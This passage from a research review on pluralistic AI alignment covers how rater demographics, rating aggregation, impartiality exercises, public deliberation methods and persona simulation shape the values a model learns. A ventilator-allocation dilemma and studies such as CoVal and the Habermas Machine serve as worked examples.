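Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* by having 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India choose between whole answers. Some answers reflected traditional values and others secular ones, and some stressed security while others stressed self-expression. In every country, substantial numbers of people leaned toward each kind of answer.

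### Groups and individuals

Knowing someone's demographics helps little in predicting their ratings. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model to predict how particular people had rated texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and, for the DICES conversations, safety. Giving the model a rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions somewhat if its training data included other ratings by that person. Giving it only an identifier for the rater improved them much more. For people not in the training data, demographics added practically nothing. Most of the earlier improvement had come from raters with unusual combinations of traits, for whom a description such as "a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree" effectively identified the individual.

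Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, found something similar in two datasets of offensive and hateful comments. Once they allowed for differences between individual raters, no demographic trait had a reliable effect by itself. Some traits mattered only for certain comments. In one dataset, for example, the number of hateful words in a comment influenced older people's ratings more than younger people's.

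According to *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), demographics added little predictive power in most datasets, but political affiliation predicted answers to an American opinion survey well. In the other datasets with demographic data, a short description of a person's values was more useful than their demographics.

These results are compatible with real gaps between groups. If two equally large groups differ by 0.3 standard deviations, group membership accounts for only about 2% of the variation in ratings. Knowing that a user is 60 is therefore a poor basis for guessing what they want. The gap can still determine what a single model does for everyone if opinion is nearly evenly split and the company's raters are mostly young.

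### What to do about a gap

The simplest way to handle disagreement is to average everyone's ratings. Taking a majority vote on each answer seems to work less well. When Ali and colleagues trained seven models on the ratings they had collected, averaging reduced toxicity by 23 points and majority voting by 16. Training on women's ratings instead of men's made a difference of only 3.5 points. In this experiment, the method of combining ratings mattered more than the raters' sex. Using only answers all raters agreed on reduced toxicity by just 4 points, but raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, so those models had much less to learn from.

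A company can also reweight its raters to match a population, as Petrova and colleagues did with census data, but it then has to choose the population. A hospital's chatbot could reasonably follow the views of the country that pays for the hospital, but it is much less clear whose views a chatbot with users in every country should follow.

Both approaches end with a single answer. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) summarizes three alternatives that Sorensen and colleagues proposed in 2024. A model with Overton pluralism presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society finds acceptable. A model with steerable pluralism faithfully adopts whatever perspective it is asked to take. A model with distributional pluralism gives answers in the same proportions as a population does.

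Suppose a user asks three such chatbots who should get the last ventilator. The first explains the case for choosing the younger patient and the case for going by order of arrival. The second argues from the user's point of view. If 59% of people favour the younger patient, the third does so in 59 out of 100 conversations.

The third approach would be useful for predicting a survey, but two hospitals that asked it for advice could get opposite answers by chance. Its answers also depend on the mix of raters, exactly as an average does. The second approach, adapting to the user, could tell a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old that their own age group has the better claim. That is harmless when people differ over tone or length, but not when they need the same ventilator. The same problem arose in Weidinger and colleagues' tree-harvesting game, where the AI assistant could follow only one rule for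 all four players. Presenting the range of views avoids taking sides, but someone still has to decide which views are reasonable, and a list of views doesn't help an AI system that has to act.

Researchers have since developed methods for all three. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to give several perspectives, whereas an earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to summarize their answers. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) adapts existing data on moral rules of thumb to test whether a model can follow different trade-offs between values. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists reward models fitted to individual users and survey questions that check whether a model's answers match a population's. The review *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language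 Models* (2026) adds that developers should state whether they want to match the judgments of everyone, a country or a particular group.

Zhang and colleagues found an obstacle for every approach based on comparisons. In their example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like an answer that mentions their faith, and others a secular one. But when the researchers drew four answers from the same model, on average only 15% of the sets included any that leaned towards traditional values. Recruiting more religious raters wouldn't help, because they can't choose answers they aren't shown. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

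### The ventilator question with different raters

The remaining option is to ask raters to judge impartially, which could shrink the gap before anyone combines the ratings. Huang and colleagues' results allow a rough calculation. Suppose a company recruits only people aged 18 to 30 and people over 60, and asks whether it is acceptable to give the last ventilator to the younger patient. If a share s of the raters are young,

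average approval = s × young approval + (1 − s) × older approval

The table compares a group of raters that is 80% young with one that is half young, before and after the veil exercise.

| Participants and question | Young | Older | 80% young raters | Equal numbers | Effect of the mix (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the checks, ordinary judgment | 66% | 33% | 59.4% | 49.5% | 9.9 |
| Passed the checks, after the exercise | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% | 0 |
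| Everyone, ordinary judgment | 65% | 33% | 58.6% | 49.0% | 9.6 |
| Everyone, after the exercise | 63% | 55% | 61.4% | 59.0% | 2.4 |

Among people who passed the checks, about 59% approve in their ordinary judgments if most raters are young, and just under half approve if the ages are balanced. If these judgments became training comparisons in the same proportions, with β at 0.1, the mostly young group would produce an assistant that approves 98% of the time, and the balanced group would produce one that approves 45% of the time. With judgments made after the exercise, either group would produce an assistant that approves 99% of the time.

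The benefit is smaller if a gap remains. Moving from 80% young raters to 50% changes the average rating by 0.3 times the gap between young raters and the others. With nobody excluded, the remaining gap is 8 points, so the average shifts by 2.4 points. The data don't rule out a true gap of 20 points, which would shift it by 6.

A company that dropped everyone who failed the comprehension check could also lose half of the older raters it had tried to recruit, so it would need a much simpler exercise.

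Even when the gap between age groups is zero, a lot of disagreement remains. After the exercise, 38% of both young and older people still rejected favouring the younger patient, yet they would have almost no influence on an assistant that approves of it 99% of the time. The company would no longer need to worry about the ages of its raters, but it would still have to decide what to do about people of every age who disagree with the majority.

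### Agreement through reflection and discussion

A rater's first answer may not be her settled view. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Four changed their minds during their interviews, and six were unsure of their judgments. Several research groups have therefore tried slower methods.

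Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) developed moral graph elicitation, in which a chatbot interviews people about what they pay attention to when facing a hard choice. Participants then judge whether moving from one person's value to another's would make someone wiser, and the values that win most of these comparisons guide the AI model. In a trial with 500 Americans on divisive questions such as advice about abortion, 89% considered the result fair, even if their own value had not won. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion, often ranked highest without anyone naming them as experts.

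An average of 89% can hide a dissatisfied group, though. If all the dissatisfied people belonged to a group that made up a fifth of the sample, more than half of that group would think the result was unfair.

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024, is designed to find wording that a small group can accept. Members write down their opinions on a political question, a language model drafts a joint statement, and the model revises it after the members criticize it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred these statements to ones written by human mediators, and their views moved closer together. But different groups can agree on different things, as Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students did when they set minimum incomes. Participants also know their own social positions throughout, so a landlord who moves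 towards her tenants' view may have been persuaded or may just have compromised.

AI companies have begun to consult the public as well. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. A model then ranked the same answers according to the company's rules of behaviour, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The people and the model differed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

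This shows less agreement about the rules than it seems to, because participants never saw the rules and the model that applied them had already learned from human preferences. OpenAI broke agreement down by topic rather than by participants' age, gender or country. It focused on preferences the crowd shared and left disagreement among participants for later research.

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) addressed some of that disagreement in *CoVal*, which publishes two versions of the reasons that participants in the same exercise wrote or rated for each question. The full version includes conflicting reasons, while the core version keeps up to four that are compatible and highly rated. The researchers say the core version often reflects the dominant views in the sample.

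They then tested both versions on new answers. The reasons summarized the crowd better than the individuals in it. The core version matched the crowd's combined ranking on 76% of pairs, but both versions predicted an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time. Accuracy on individual choices was similar for the original participants and for newcomers from 31 countries, so the reasons carried over to a different crowd.

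### Models that imitate groups

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so developers are tempted to ask a language model to answer as, say, an older woman or a conservative. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, tested this approach with 10,000 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. They assigned contrasting identities to three models, all now old, and compared the models' answers with survey data from real people.

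Real groups differed only slightly, with the largest differences by age and gender, and every group had the same nine basic preferences, such as saving more people rather than fewer. The models' preferences varied more with the identity they were given, especially a political one. GPT-4o normally favoured people of higher social status, as humans do, but reversed this preference when told to be progressive, which greatly exaggerated a small difference among humans.

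Imitation can also fail by making different people's views too similar. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), a difference of almost 16 years in the imagined person's age changed the models' moral ratings by at most 0.22 points, and usually by less than 0.1. The models also gave the highest possible rating much more often than people did.

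So developers can't scale down a model's answers on the assumption that it exaggerates gaps, because it may not reproduce a gap at all. Better training may not fix this, since Orlikowski and colleagues found that a model trained on real ratings learned almost nothing from demographics that applied to new people. Imitated raters would be especially unhelpful for measuring self-interest, because a model told that it is 70 has no stake in who gets the ventilator. Its answers behind a veil of ignorance therefore can't show how having a stake affects real people.

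### Minority knowledge and self-interest

Asking everyone to judge impartially could discard what some people know from experience. Women in Ali and colleagues' study found the answers more toxic than men did. If the women recognized insults that the men missed, the gap reflects knowledge that the men wouldn't gain behind a veil of ignorance.

Hitzig and colleagues' data include a similar loss. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted the answer to explain the practice's Islamic context. Others wanted no religious commentary. The core version keeps the requests for a neutral tone and some mention of gender equality, but drops the Islamic context. A Senegalese reader might think the answer left out the main thing.

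Preserving every gap means preserving those that come from self-interest, too. A chatbot that adapted to its users could tell restaurant owners that a higher minimum wage is unfair and waiters that it is fair, and give each group better arguments for its view. Having to give reasons didn't reduce self-interested bias in Lu and colleagues' studies, so getting reasons from a chatbot probably wouldn't either. Averaging across all users would at least partly cancel out the two biases, but only if the raters included as many waiters as owners.

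A company can try to find out why the women and men rated the answers differently. It could ask the women to mark the words they found toxic and explain why, then show the men these explanations and have them rate the answers again. If the men's ratings moved towards the women's, the women had probably noticed something real, and the company should use the women's ratings instead of averaging them with the men's. If the gap stayed, both groups could rate answers that insult people of a nationality none of the raters share. If the gap disappeared there, that would suggest loyalty to one's own sex, or familiarity with insults that are hard to explain. If it persisted, the groups would more likely differ in how much rudeness they tolerate, and a setting each user can change is probably enough.
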